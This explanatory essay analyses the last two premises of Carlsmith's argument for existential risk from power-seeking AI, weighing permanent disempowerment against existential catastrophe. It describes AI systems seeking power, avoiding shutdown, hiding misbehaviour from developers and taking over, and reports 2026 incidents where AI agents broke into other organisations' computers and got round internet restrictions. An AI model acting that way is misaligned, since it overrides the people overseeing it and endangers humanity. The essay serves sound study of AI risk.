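# Disempowerment and existential catastrophe as separate premises in estimates of risk from power-seeking AI

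## The six-premise argument and its last two steps

Some researchers worry that advanced artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, roughly the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Their estimates of how likely this is vary widely, and it is hard to see from the numbers alone where two people disagree. One remedy is a risk decomposition, in which the estimator splits the outcome into steps, gives each step a probability assuming the earlier steps have happened, and multiplies the probabilities. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith produced the best-known decomposition of AI risk in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while working at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. His argument has six premises about AI systems that seek power their makers never meant them to have, and from them he estimates a probability of about 5% that such power-seeking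 causes an existential catastrophe by 2070.

The last two premises are easy to mistake for one. The disempowerment premise is that AI systems permanently disempower humanity, to which Carlsmith assigns a 40% probability given the earlier premises. The catastrophe premise is that this disempowerment amounts to an existential catastrophe, to which he assigns 95%.

### How the multiplication works

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the supposition that another is true. The notation is P(B | A), and it equals the probability that A and B both hold, divided by the probability that A holds. It follows that

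P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

Suppose a traveller thinks there is a 50% chance that her first train will be late, and an 80% chance that she will miss her connection if it is. The chance that both happen is then 40%. The 80% figure doesn't measure how likely the first train is to be late, so a traveller who fully expects it to be on time could accept the same figure.

A longer chain works the same way, with each new factor conditional on all the steps before it:

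P(1 to 6 all true) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5).

The probabilities that Carlsmith puts into this formula are credences, his own degrees of belief, since there is no record of past AI takeovers from which to count frequencies. The 40% and 95% are also conditional. The 40% is the chance that humans lose power to machines in a world where powerful systems exist, people have strong reasons to build them, safe versions are much harder to make than dangerous ones, and the dangerous ones have already done enormous damage. The 95% applies only to the still smaller set of worlds where humanity has then lost power permanently.

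### The systems and the behaviour in question

Carlsmith limits the argument to APS systems, which are systems with advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and military or political strategy. This is a lower bar than superintelligence or the ability to do any job a person can. Carlsmith set it low deliberately and concedes that some systems that meet it might not be very threatening.

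Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of a model of the world. Writing a good business plan on request does not by itself qualify a language model as an agentic planner, because it may not be choosing its output to further any objective. Strategic awareness depends on how much the planner's model of the world covers. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans its moves, but its model covers only the board. A strategically aware planner could work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or if someone tried to switch it off.

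In the report, Carlsmith uses "misaligned" only for unintended behaviour that results from problems with a system's objectives. A car that fails to brake because of a dirty sensor has malfunctioned but is not misaligned. Misaligned power-seeking is any unintended attempt to gain or keep power that results from faulty objectives. Power helps with almost any objective, so a capable planner with the wrong goal may have an incentive to seek it. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread.

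This reasoning is called instrumental convergence, and the middle of the argument depends heavily on it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that its leading defences are too weak to support that part of the argument. He points out that money would further many of his own goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. To conclude that AI systems would disempower humanity, one has to show that they would pursue power with almost no regard for the harm to others, which is a much stronger claim than that power would be useful to them.

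### The six premises and their credences

Every premise in the table below is a claim about what happens by 2070. The credences are Carlsmith's from April 2021, and the last column shows their running product.

| Premise | Credence, given the premises above it | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% | 52% |
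| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, with high impact (over $1 trillion of damage in total). | 65% | 14% |
| 5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking scales to the point of permanently disempowering roughly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
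| 6. Catastrophe: this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith explains each number in a few sentences. The 65% on feasibility is his own forecast, drawing on research then under way at Open Philanthropy, including a model by Ajeya Cotra that gave a probability above 65% for "transformative" AI by 2070. He puts 80% on incentives because he expects planning and strategic awareness to be useful for much of what people want machines to do. The remaining 20% mostly covers the possibility that collections of specialised systems, none of them APS systems, will do this work.

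He is less sure that alignment will be hard in the sense the argument needs, and puts the probability at 40%. He thinks it would be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power improperly, whatever its inputs. But a system only has to behave well on the inputs it actually receives, and developers who deploy a doubtful system face regulation, liability and public anger. If alignment does turn out to be hard, he thinks serious failures are likely, because the least careful developers will use the systems anyway and the rest will feel pressure to follow.

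A trillion dollars of damage, which he estimates is about six Hurricane Katrinas, is still far from the disempowerment of everyone, and he does not think trouble on that scale is certain to grow into a permanent loss of human power. But a world that has let matters get so far seems to him to be in a dire state, and he settles on 40% for this step too.

He asks readers to treat all of this as very tentative. When he put low and high values into the chain, the total ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also worries that the method may understate the risk. People may fail to imagine what they would believe if the earlier premises had come true, and so set the later credences too low. They may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case adding premises lowers the total whatever the subject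 (critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy). And the conclusion could be true even if a premise is false, for instance if a dangerous system is deployed by accident. For that last reason, he treats the product as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two.

As a partial check, he restated the argument with only three premises in an appendix. The third premise, that deployed systems disempower humans "at a scale that constitutes existential catastrophe", covers the original argument from its fourth step onward. He gives it 20%, and the total again comes out at about 5%. This version does not show how much of the remaining 80% is doubt that humans would lose power and how much, if any, is doubt that losing it would be an existential catastrophe.

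### Later versions

In May 2022 Carlsmith added notes to the report saying that his overall estimate had risen above 10%. The notes do not break this estimate down by premise, and the report still lists the 2021 credences, which multiply to about 5%. Readers therefore have little evidence of which premise he had come to find more likely. The increase cannot have come mainly from the last premise, which was already at 95% and had almost no room to rise.

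In March 2023, Carlsmith announced a version less than half as long in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) then published it as the chapter "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" in *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford University Press collection about the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.

The chapter keeps catastrophe as a separate final premise. Thorstad, a critic of the argument and one of the book's editors, takes his statement of it directly from the chapter and reports only two changes. He labels each premise and drops the conditional form. Carlsmith keeps that form, and without it the credences could not simply be multiplied. Thorstad's last premise, that "such disempowerment will constitute an existential catastrophe", matches the 2021 abstract word for word, and the 2070 deadline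 is also the same. His fifth premise refers to the "full" disempowerment of humanity, as the abstract does, but the premise in the body of the 2021 report also includes the word "permanently".

In his announcement, Carlsmith quoted a passage from the conclusion that contains one number, again a total. He gives a probability of greater than 10% that he will live to see the human species permanently and involuntarily disempowered. In the 2022 notes, the same figure was his probability of existential catastrophe. The two are nearly interchangeable for him because he put 95% on the step from disempowerment to existential catastrophe in April 2021. A reader who seriously doubts that step could not substitute one probability for the other so freely. Neither the notes nor the announcement gives a revised credence for any single premise, and Thorstad's restatement gives no credences.

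An appendix to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also separates the two steps. It matches Carlsmith's premises to a somewhat different list of claims. The list has one entry for misaligned power-seeking leading to permanent human disempowerment and another for that disempowerment being an existential catastrophe.

### A prediction and a judgment of value

Carlsmith gives more attention to the disempowerment premise than to the final one, on existential catastrophe. He writes in his introduction that he will focus on premises two to five and say only a few words about the first and the last. He supports the disempowerment premise with a long section on correction, meaning whether people could contain misaligned systems after deployment. Its five parts cover how fast capabilities might escalate, whether small failures would come early enough to serve as warnings,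 what would decide a contest for power between humans and machines, whether each failure would prompt recalls, laws and treaties that prevent the next, and whether the two sides might end up sharing power.

The section on catastrophe has no subdivisions and fills a page or two. He mentions some possible reasons for optimism about a future in the hands of AI systems, briefly answers one of them, and says he won't go into much depth. Of the 95%, he writes, "I haven't thought about this one very much".

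The last step needs a different kind of support from the step before it, though it may be close to a formality. The disempowerment premise is a prediction of an event that depends on what AI systems and people do, so the relevant evidence is about capabilities, institutions and conflict. Carlsmith chose 2070 as his date so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or falsified. That is reasonable for this premise, although no one could confirm at the time that the disempowerment was permanent.

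The catastrophe premise assumes that disempowerment has happened and concerns whether the futures that remain are drastically worse than the ones civilisation could have reached before. Part of the answer is again a prediction, since much would depend on what the AI systems did with their power, whether they were conscious, and how far their objectives overlapped with human ones. But an observer in 2071 who knew all of that would still have to judge whether such a future was good and how it compared with the futures humanity had lost, which further observation of the AI systems would not settle.

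The objections to the two premises differ in the same way. Thorstad lists several ways a sceptic might attack the argument besides his own objection to instrumental convergence. A sceptic can challenge the disempowerment premise by distinguishing several things the word might mean and doubting that the worst of them will happen. The objections to the catastrophe premise come from moral philosophy. Some philosophers deny that adding happy people makes the world better, so a future without humanity need not be worse for lacking them. Our descendants might also suffer, or whatever replaced us might be wiser and more numerous than we are.

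Someone could therefore accept Carlsmith's whole account of how humans lose control and still reject his last step. Someone else could think disempowerment very unlikely but be certain that it would be a catastrophe. The 40% and the 95% enter the formula in the same way, but knowledge of AI development, or a good record at forecasting wars and elections, is a much more obvious qualification for judging the 40% than the 95%.

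## What permanent disempowerment means and what evidence supports it

The disempowerment premise is that some of the misaligned power-seeking in the fourth premise "will scale (in aggregate) to the point of permanently disempowering ~all of humanity". Carlsmith does not define "disempower" or "permanently". He uses "power" loosely to mean whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives, and in his introduction he describes humans as disempowered relative to the systems they have created. He acknowledges in a footnote that people may understand individual premises differently, but he thinks the overall probability of permanent human disempowerment by 2070 is less ambiguous. Even so, the phrase is vague enough that two people who both say 40% may be forecasting quite different outcomes.

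### The wording of the premise

The premise covers only power that misaligned systems gain by seeking it. Carlsmith leaves out scenarios in which AI systems give too much power to the wrong people or misaligned systems cause a catastrophe without seeking power. If a dictator used obedient AI systems to rule everyone else, nearly all of humanity would be powerless, but the premise would still be false.

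"In aggregate" means that no single system has to take control. The premise would be true if many misaligned systems competed with one another for influence and humans ended up with no influence. Carlsmith compares this to the position of chimpanzees, who have no power relative to humans even though no single human or institution rules the world.

The "~" in front of "all of humanity" means "roughly", so the premise would presumably still hold if a few people kept some influence. The "~" applies to the number of people, not to how much power each of them loses. The premise also doesn't require anyone to die. Carlsmith mentions extinction as one route to disempowerment, but he says misaligned systems could also gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services. The outcomes he has in mind therefore range from everyone's death to a world where people are alive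 and perhaps prosperous.

Carlsmith adds "unintentional" later, in his section on catastrophe. There the word concerns what humanity as a whole has chosen, whereas the power-seeking in the fourth premise is unintended in the sense that the designers did not intend their system to behave that way. He thinks sharing power with AI systems may turn out to be right, provided people choose it deliberately and understand what they are doing. If AI systems took control against their makers' wishes and most people came to approve a generation later, Carlsmith would presumably still count the takeover as unintentional, because humanity had not chosen it when it happened.

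### Three kinds of disempowerment

"Disempowering" is the hardest word to define. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes three possible meanings. He assumes that AI systems will acquire a great deal of power and asks whether humans would then lose theirs, a step he thinks other writers have neglected.

Humans might suffer what Bales calls domination, which is illegitimate power over someone. One person has power over another if they can get the other to do things they would not otherwise do. This can be harmless, as when a basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good. AI systems that ran the armed forces and the economy could probably control people at any time, and on some views this ability would amount to domination even if they never used it. Bales thinks his assumptions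 fairly easily imply that they would have this ability, so he concentrates on whether they would use it.

Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to build good lives for themselves. Incapacitated people might be unable to get food and shelter, form relationships or do anything they find meaningful.

Disenfranchisement means that humanity as a species loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. A human dictator who decided everything on a whim would not disenfranchise humanity in this sense, because a human would still be in charge.

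Bales argues that whether humans must lose power when AI systems gain it depends on the kind of power. Nobody can dominate without someone else being dominated, but one party can gain the power to do things without another losing it. A researcher who cures cancer and becomes rich can do more than before, and so can the patients. Instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any objective, concerns this power to do things. Someone who argues that AI systems will gain power, that power always comes at another's expense, and that humans will therefore lose it is using "power" in two senses. Bales avoids the term "zero-sum" because it would require a common scale for adding up gains and losses.

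A better argument has to show either that AI systems would come to dominate people, or that people would lose power because of how AI systems acquired and used their own. Bales sets out what each form of disempowerment would require.

Domination requires AI systems to have a reason to control people, such as using human labour or preventing people from switching them off or building a rival. The systems would have to be strong enough to control humans, but not so strong that humans were neither useful nor dangerous to them. Bales calls this range of capability the Goldilocks zone. He leaves open whether it exists, since any system strong enough to control humans might be too strong to need them. Force would also have to work better than trade. Nations often find it cheaper to buy from their neighbours than to conquer them, and an AI system that used force would risk retaliation by humans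 and by any AI systems humans still controlled. Bales concedes that trade can itself be a way of controlling people.

Incapacitation depends mainly on how broad the systems' goals are. A stock-trading system might have the goal of giving advice on one trade within the next minute, or of making as much money as possible forever. Systems with modest goals and power over people might just employ them and restrict their access to a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do. A system with an unlimited goal would have a reason to extract all the work it could from people and to suppress even minor interference. It might also take the resources that people need to live. This last danger doesn't depend on the Goldilocks zone, because a system could use up the land and energy without any interest in the people.

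Disenfranchisement also becomes more likely if goals are broad, because a system with modest aims has little reason to steer civilisation. Bales allows for exceptions. If seizing control were very easy, a coalition of systems might do it just to secure each member's modest aims. Many systems with narrow goals might also disenfranchise humanity through their combined effects, without any of them trying to.

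He ends with ten claims that matter to the case for radical disempowerment. Four are about the systems' goals, three about their ability to gain power and three about the circumstances in which they would use it. Disempowerment could happen without all ten being true, and would not be certain even if they were. He thinks the case is fairly strong if AI systems become far more capable than humans and pursue power without limit for the sake of broad goals. But he considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative and leans towards scepticism.

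Carlsmith's earlier premises include some of these claims, such as that AI systems will have goals and that these will lead some of them to seek power. The 40% has to cover much of the rest, including how broad the goals are, whether the systems can overpower people and whether they would benefit from doing so.

### What Bales does not argue

Thorstad cites Bales twice and describes him differently each time. In a list of ways to resist Carlsmith's argument, he cites Bales only for the option of doubting that the worst kinds of disempowerment will come about, which is a fair description. Later he says Bales argues that many senses of disempowerment could fall well short of existential catastrophe.

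Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely powerful AI systems, which is a claim about likelihood. He says in his introduction, and again in his notes, that he will mostly set aside how undesirable the different forms are and whether some might even be desirable. He explains the term "existential risk" in a footnote but does not ask which forms of disempowerment would qualify.

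Thorstad's reading has some basis in Bales's examples. Bales describes people who work for AI employers and may still live well, and a humanity that keeps most of Earth while AI systems take the rest of the galaxy. A reader could conclude that neither outcome is an existential catastrophe, but only by making a value judgment that Bales declines to make. The galaxy example is doubtful support for that conclusion, since humanity would have lost almost everything it might otherwise have reached.

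### Hard cases

The galaxy example also shows that the premise can be read in more than one way. Humans in it govern themselves and can live well, but they have no say in most of what civilisation becomes. Bales suggests this might come about because the AI systems care a little about human welfare, or because humans have weapons destructive enough that taking Earth is not worth the risk. He classes the outcome as disenfranchisement. Carlsmith might also count it as disempowerment, since he describes humans as disempowered "relative to" AI systems, but someone who takes disempowerment to mean the loss of all power would not.

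Bales leaves the question somewhat open because he finds it hard to separate from value. The less desirable the outcome is, he thinks, the more reasonable it is to call it disempowerment. This complicates estimating the last two premises separately. Someone who uses the word only for bad outcomes has already made part of the judgment about catastrophe before reaching the final premise, which will then look almost certain.

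The case is clearer if the comfortable humans have no say on Earth either. They might have food, medicine and entertainment but no way to change how the AI systems run the world. This would satisfy the premise on almost any reading, provided that misaligned systems had taken power and the arrangement was permanent.

Carlsmith briefly considers worlds in which people cannot remove misaligned systems or will not accept the consequences of removing them. For example, a system might have made so many copies of itself that people could get rid of it only by shutting down the internet or destroying every computer. He describes people in these worlds as sharing power but not losing it entirely, so the fifth premise would be false. He doesn't say how small the human share could become before people counted as disempowered. Bales can treat disenfranchisement as a matter of degree, but a forecaster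 who gives the premise a single probability has to choose a threshold.

If AI systems seized power and humans took it back a century later, the premise of permanent disempowerment would be false, no matter how many people had died in the meantime. That century of subjugation would be one of the worst events in history, but it would add nothing to Carlsmith's 5% estimate, which covers only a permanent loss of power. Bales mentions a milder version, in which a system disempowers people while it passes through the Goldilocks zone and leaves them alone once it no longer needs or fears them.

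### Why nobody could confirm permanence by 2070

A recovery would prove that humans' loss of power to AI was temporary, but no finite period without one can prove that the loss is permanent, because humans might still regain power later. Suppose AI systems take over in 2060. They might rule for ever, or humans might overthrow them in 2160. If events were identical in both futures until 2070, no one could tell from what had been observed by then which future they were in.

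Observers in 2070 might have very good reasons to expect disempowerment to be permanent, for example if AI systems controlled every weapons factory and data centre. But they would be forecasting this rather than observing it. Extinction comes closest to settling whether the loss is permanent, although no humans would be left to confirm it.

The premise is easier to refute than to confirm. It would be false if humans were plainly running the world in 2070 and no misaligned systems were close to taking control. Even that could be hard to establish, because Carlsmith thinks some systems might behave well long after deployment and seek power openly only when they were likely to succeed. People could still hold every important office in 2070 but have lost any realistic way to prevent a takeover. The premise's wording doesn't make clear whether that would count as disempowerment by 2070.

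The 40% therefore combines two estimates:

P(permanent loss of power) = P(loss of power by 2070) × P(humans never recover it | loss of power by 2070).

The probability that humans lose power and the probability that the loss is permanent are both conditional on the first four premises. A person could reach 40% by giving the loss a probability of 50% and its permanence 80%, or by reversing those figures. Events up to 2070 could test only whether humans lose power. Carlsmith does not divide his 40% in this way, and most of his argument for it concerns whether humans would lose power at all. He expects the loss to last mainly because systems with long-term goals would have an incentive to keep increasing their power.

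### Losing influence without a takeover

People might also lose power without any AI system seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve human interests as well as they do for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. More importantly, these institutions need people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. States that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can become less responsive to them.

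If AI systems could do nearly all of this work better or more cheaply, firms and governments would have strong reasons to replace people, and those that refused would fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues warn that some remedies would only move the problem elsewhere. A government might tax AI companies and give everyone an income, but its citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed their work or taxes.

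"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may remain wealthy while they lose influence over the economy and the state. In the absolute form, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. In Bales's terms, relative disempowerment resembles disenfranchisement, and the absolute form adds incapacitation.

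If people permanently lost power by handing their economy over to machines, that would not satisfy Carlsmith's fifth premise. The process needs no coordinated power-seeking, and every AI system involved might be doing what its owner asked. Its probability would therefore have to be added to Carlsmith's total. This route could overlap with power-seeking, since misaligned systems might gain power by providing useful services to a society that was already making the handover. It is also hard to say whether such a loss would be unintentional, because people would choose many of the steps even if they never chose the result.

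Kulveit and colleagues have a good reason to expect the loss to last. People might reverse it through strikes, elections or the threat of revolt, but those are the powers they would be losing. However, the argument relies on incentives and historical analogies, and no society has yet run without human labour. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while human influence declines. If progress stopped partway, society would still need people for whatever the machines could not do.

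They infer existential catastrophe from disempowerment without a separate premise. For the absolute form, they argue that people might be unable to keep themselves alive. In the relative form, living standards need not fall, but they say humanity would lose an enormous amount of potential because it could no longer direct resources to its own ends. That is a value judgment, which Carlsmith would leave to his last premise.

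### Carlsmith's grounds for 40%

Carlsmith doesn't calculate the 40% from anything more basic. He goes through the considerations on each side and then picks a number.

He begins with take-off, the transition to a much higher and riskier level of AI capability. Take-off could be fast or unexpectedly abrupt, leave one actor far ahead, or feed on itself as AI systems helped to improve AI. He thinks all of these matter, but that disempowerment could happen without any of them. He would consider the human position tenuous, however fast take-off was, if almost all of the most capable systems sought power in misaligned ways and also drove and controlled most scientific, technological and economic growth. A fast take-off would make matters worse by leaving less time to learn from failures.

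Carlsmith expects warning shots, meaning early misbehaviour in systems weak enough to correct, such as lying, breaking out of a contained environment or gaining access to resources without permission. But he doubts that these would be enough. Developers might correct the behaviour without correcting the objective behind it, so that a system penalised for lying learned to avoid only the lies that people would detect. More capable systems would also be better at predicting what people would notice, so the warnings might become rarer while the danger grew. And some people would go on using the systems even if they understood the risk. He compares this to climate change, where the first calculations of the greenhouse effect date from 1896 and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, but the problem is still getting worse.

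A system that sought power would also have to win it from people and from other AI systems. It might need scarce computing power, long physical experiments, or chip factories that cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide. Its opponents would have better defences than people had in 2021, including AI systems that follow instructions. But copies of one system might coordinate far better than groups of people do, and a system could take over automated factories and weapons more easily than ones that need human crews. Threats of retaliation might not deter a system that has no territory to strike.

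Serious failures could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements. Carlsmith is somewhat encouraged that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, that nuclear weapons have spread less than he would have predicted in 1950, and that people have refrained from cloning humans. But safer AI systems might cost more or do less, which would put cautious developers at a disadvantage, and institutions might not keep up if capabilities grew very quickly. He also doubts that a compromise with misaligned systems would be stable.

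Some of these considerations have already lowered Carlsmith's estimate for the fourth premise. He gives a 35% chance that high-impact failures won't happen, partly because he expects people to have seen warning shots by then and perhaps to have acted on them. The fifth premise applies only if any such response failed to prevent more than a trillion dollars of damage. Someone who gives the fifth premise a low probability because they expect people to learn from small failures may therefore be counting the same reason twice.

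Even damage far above the trillion-dollar threshold might not end human control. Carlsmith cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, and its government and economy survived. Another reader could accept all his considerations and still put the probability of permanent disempowerment at 15% or 70%.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from more than one company acted outside their authorisation, and some broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI described one such attack in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), and Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in August. The Press Trust of India reported a wider pause in September, after an agent got round restrictions on its internet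 access.

These are warning shots in Carlsmith's sense. They show that capable agents sometimes take access nobody gave them, and that developers can notice this and sometimes stop work in response. The September incident came after the first pause, so whatever OpenAI had changed by then did not prevent another failure. But the incidents are more relevant to whether AI systems will seek power in unintended ways than to whether they would permanently disempower humanity. The 40% applies to a world where deployed systems have already done more than a trillion dollars of damage, while these incidents happened during tests and training and did nowhere near that much damage. Breaking into a computer during a test does not show that an agent wants lasting control over people, and a company's ability to pause its own training does not show that governments could regain control of systems that had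 already spread around the world.

### How much power would AI systems seek?

Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this is enough for Carlsmith's argument. He separates three claims about things such as money and survival, which he calls values:

- **Goal Realization:** several values would increase an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
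- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue several such values.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if successful, would disempower humanity permanently and cause an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad thinks Carlsmith's last two premises need Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and that writers too often argue only for Goal Realization. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung argued that misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity because doing so is useful for many misaligned goals. His paper predates Thorstad's but contains the step that Thorstad rejects. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe the argument more cautiously, as a claim that dangerous power-seeking is likely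 under certain assumptions.

One could defend the step by appealing to misalignment. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees, and that a system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To be a threat on the scale Carlsmith describes, a system would have to give far too little weight to disempowering people, or value something else so much that it outweighed their loss. There is good evidence that training can produce the wrong goals. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys collected the keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. But Thorstad points out that many such examples involve very simple systems, while language models have a good grasp of what people want. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether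 it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

This is weak evidence about what such a system would do. Carlsmith pointed out in 2021 that a sufficiently capable system would understand how people wanted it to behave, whatever its real objectives. The agents that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 could presumably have explained why they should not have done so. Thorstad could fairly reply that breaking into a computer is very far from disempowering humanity.

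Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems will tend to seek power. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 model by Alexander Turner and colleagues, in which an agent moves between states and receives a reward in each. In simplified notation, they define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward for being in the current state s, and V*(s) is the greatest total reward the agent can get starting from s, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves only future rewards, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

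Turner and colleagues compare states by rearranging the rewards, and prove that a state that offers all the options of another and more has at least as much power under most rearrangements. An agent that is switched off has only one option, to stay off, so avoiding shutdown is better under most reward functions. They conjecture from this that agents with such reward functions would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

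Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity, since an agent might want to keep its options open so that it could save the whales. He also imagines replacing the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, which would give designers an easy way to make agents safe. If one replies that an intelligent agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, then counting options is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and the original result about shutdown is in doubt too.

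Thorstad's last objection is that the theorem is about rearranged values, not the values an agent is likely to have. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. One can swap those numbers on paper, but that doesn't mean he could easily have grown up with the opposite preferences, because people don't get their values at random from upbringing, and AI systems don't get theirs at random from training.

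These are strong objections to using the theorem as evidence that AI systems will disempower people, but they have less effect on Carlsmith's 40%, which assumes that some deployed systems have already caused more than a trillion dollars in damage by seeking power. Thorstad's objections are mainly reasons to lower the probabilities of the third and fourth premises, where he says the argument relies most on instrumental convergence. The fifth premise depends on whether systems that had already done so much harm could and would go much further.

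Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is also stronger than the fifth premise requires. It concerns a wide range of intelligent agents, whereas Carlsmith needs only some deployed systems to seek power successfully. Many systems could also disempower humanity together even if none sought much power individually, a possibility that Bales mentions but leaves for another paper. Thorstad's definition also requires the disempowerment to be existentially catastrophic, which is Carlsmith's sixth premise. If AI systems took permanent control and then created a good future, the fifth premise would be true even though no existential catastrophe had occurred.

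## What makes an outcome an existential catastrophe

Whether a permanent AI takeover would necessarily be an existential catastrophe depends partly on what the term means. Carlsmith gives a loose definition and invites readers to substitute their own. Although the usual definitions classify most disasters the same way, they can differ on takeovers, because a takeover gives control of the future to systems that could make it very good but may have no interest in doing so.

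### The definitions

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defines an existential risk as one that threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or "the permanent and ...". An existential catastrophe is an event that brings about either outcome.

Bostrom divides these events into four classes according to how they affect technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation's productivity and control over nature are close to the greatest feasible. Humanity might die out before reaching maturity, or survive but never reach it. It might reach maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", which he calls a flawed realisation. Or it might reach maturity without such flaws and ruin its prospects later. A realisation is dismal if it yields only a small part of the value that was possible, and irremediable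 if nobody can feasibly put it right. One of his examples is a world where machines replace biological intelligence but have no consciousness, so that even if the world were immensely rich, nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth.

Toby Ord's *The precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord describes the loss as a kind of lock-in, in which the world could be stuck without people, without civilisation, or with a civilisation in some terrible form. The destruction does not have to be complete. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes his remark that in any such catastrophe "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains", though he leaves the exact threshold vague.

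Carlsmith, loosely following Ord, defines an existential catastrophe as an event that "drastically reduces the value of the trajectories along ...". He leaves permanence out of this definition, but his fifth premise already includes it.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys these and other candidates. She prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity", where expected value is the average value of all the ways the future might go, weighted by their probabilities. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, had proposed a similar definition without the word "permanent". Greaves adds that word to exclude a far-fetched case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people, tortures them all and dies, after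 which history goes on as before. The suffering might outweigh everything good in the rest of the future, but it would end, whereas the risks people actually worry about would make the future worse for as long as it lasted.

She measures the loss against a baseline in which humanity immediately and painlessly goes extinct. In simplified notation,

fraction lost = (E_before − E_after) / (E_before − E_extinct),

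where each E is the expected value of the future in the situation named. The event is an existential catastrophe if this fraction is above some threshold. Because the formula uses only differences, nobody has to decide what a future of exactly zero value would be.

### Who counts as humanity

Bostrom, Ord and Greaves all use "humanity" to mean more than *Homo sapiens*. Bostrom means intelligent life that began on Earth, since he sees no reason to think that the boundaries of a biological species match what people have reason to value. Greaves adds that this life should be sentient, but she allows that a takeover by non-sentient AI might not be an existential catastrophe if the AI went on to create many beings with good lives. Ord singles out humans because they are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons. In a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about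 humanity*, he says that any new kinds of moral agents that people create should count as humanity too.

The extinction clause in Bostrom's definition covers all intelligent life that began on Earth, so it is less relevant to AI takeover than it looks. If misaligned systems killed every human being and went on running the planet, such life would not have died out. The killing would be worse than any crime in history, but whether it was an existential catastrophe in his sense would depend on what the machines did afterwards. Bostrom points out that one can identify extinction and stagnation without a value judgment, but that calling a realisation flawed requires one. Unless the machines died out or stopped developing before technological maturity, someone would have to judge whether their civilisation was a flawed realisation.

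Under Ord's definition, it matters whether the systems in charge are moral agents, meaning that they can respond to moral reasons. This differs from being a moral patient, a being whose interests matter for its own sake, because a machine might be able to suffer but unable to act on a moral argument. If the systems are moral agents, humanity in Ord's sense still controls its future, and whatever they could achieve is part of its potential. If they aren't, what they could achieve is arguably no longer humanity's potential.

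### The best open future and the expected future

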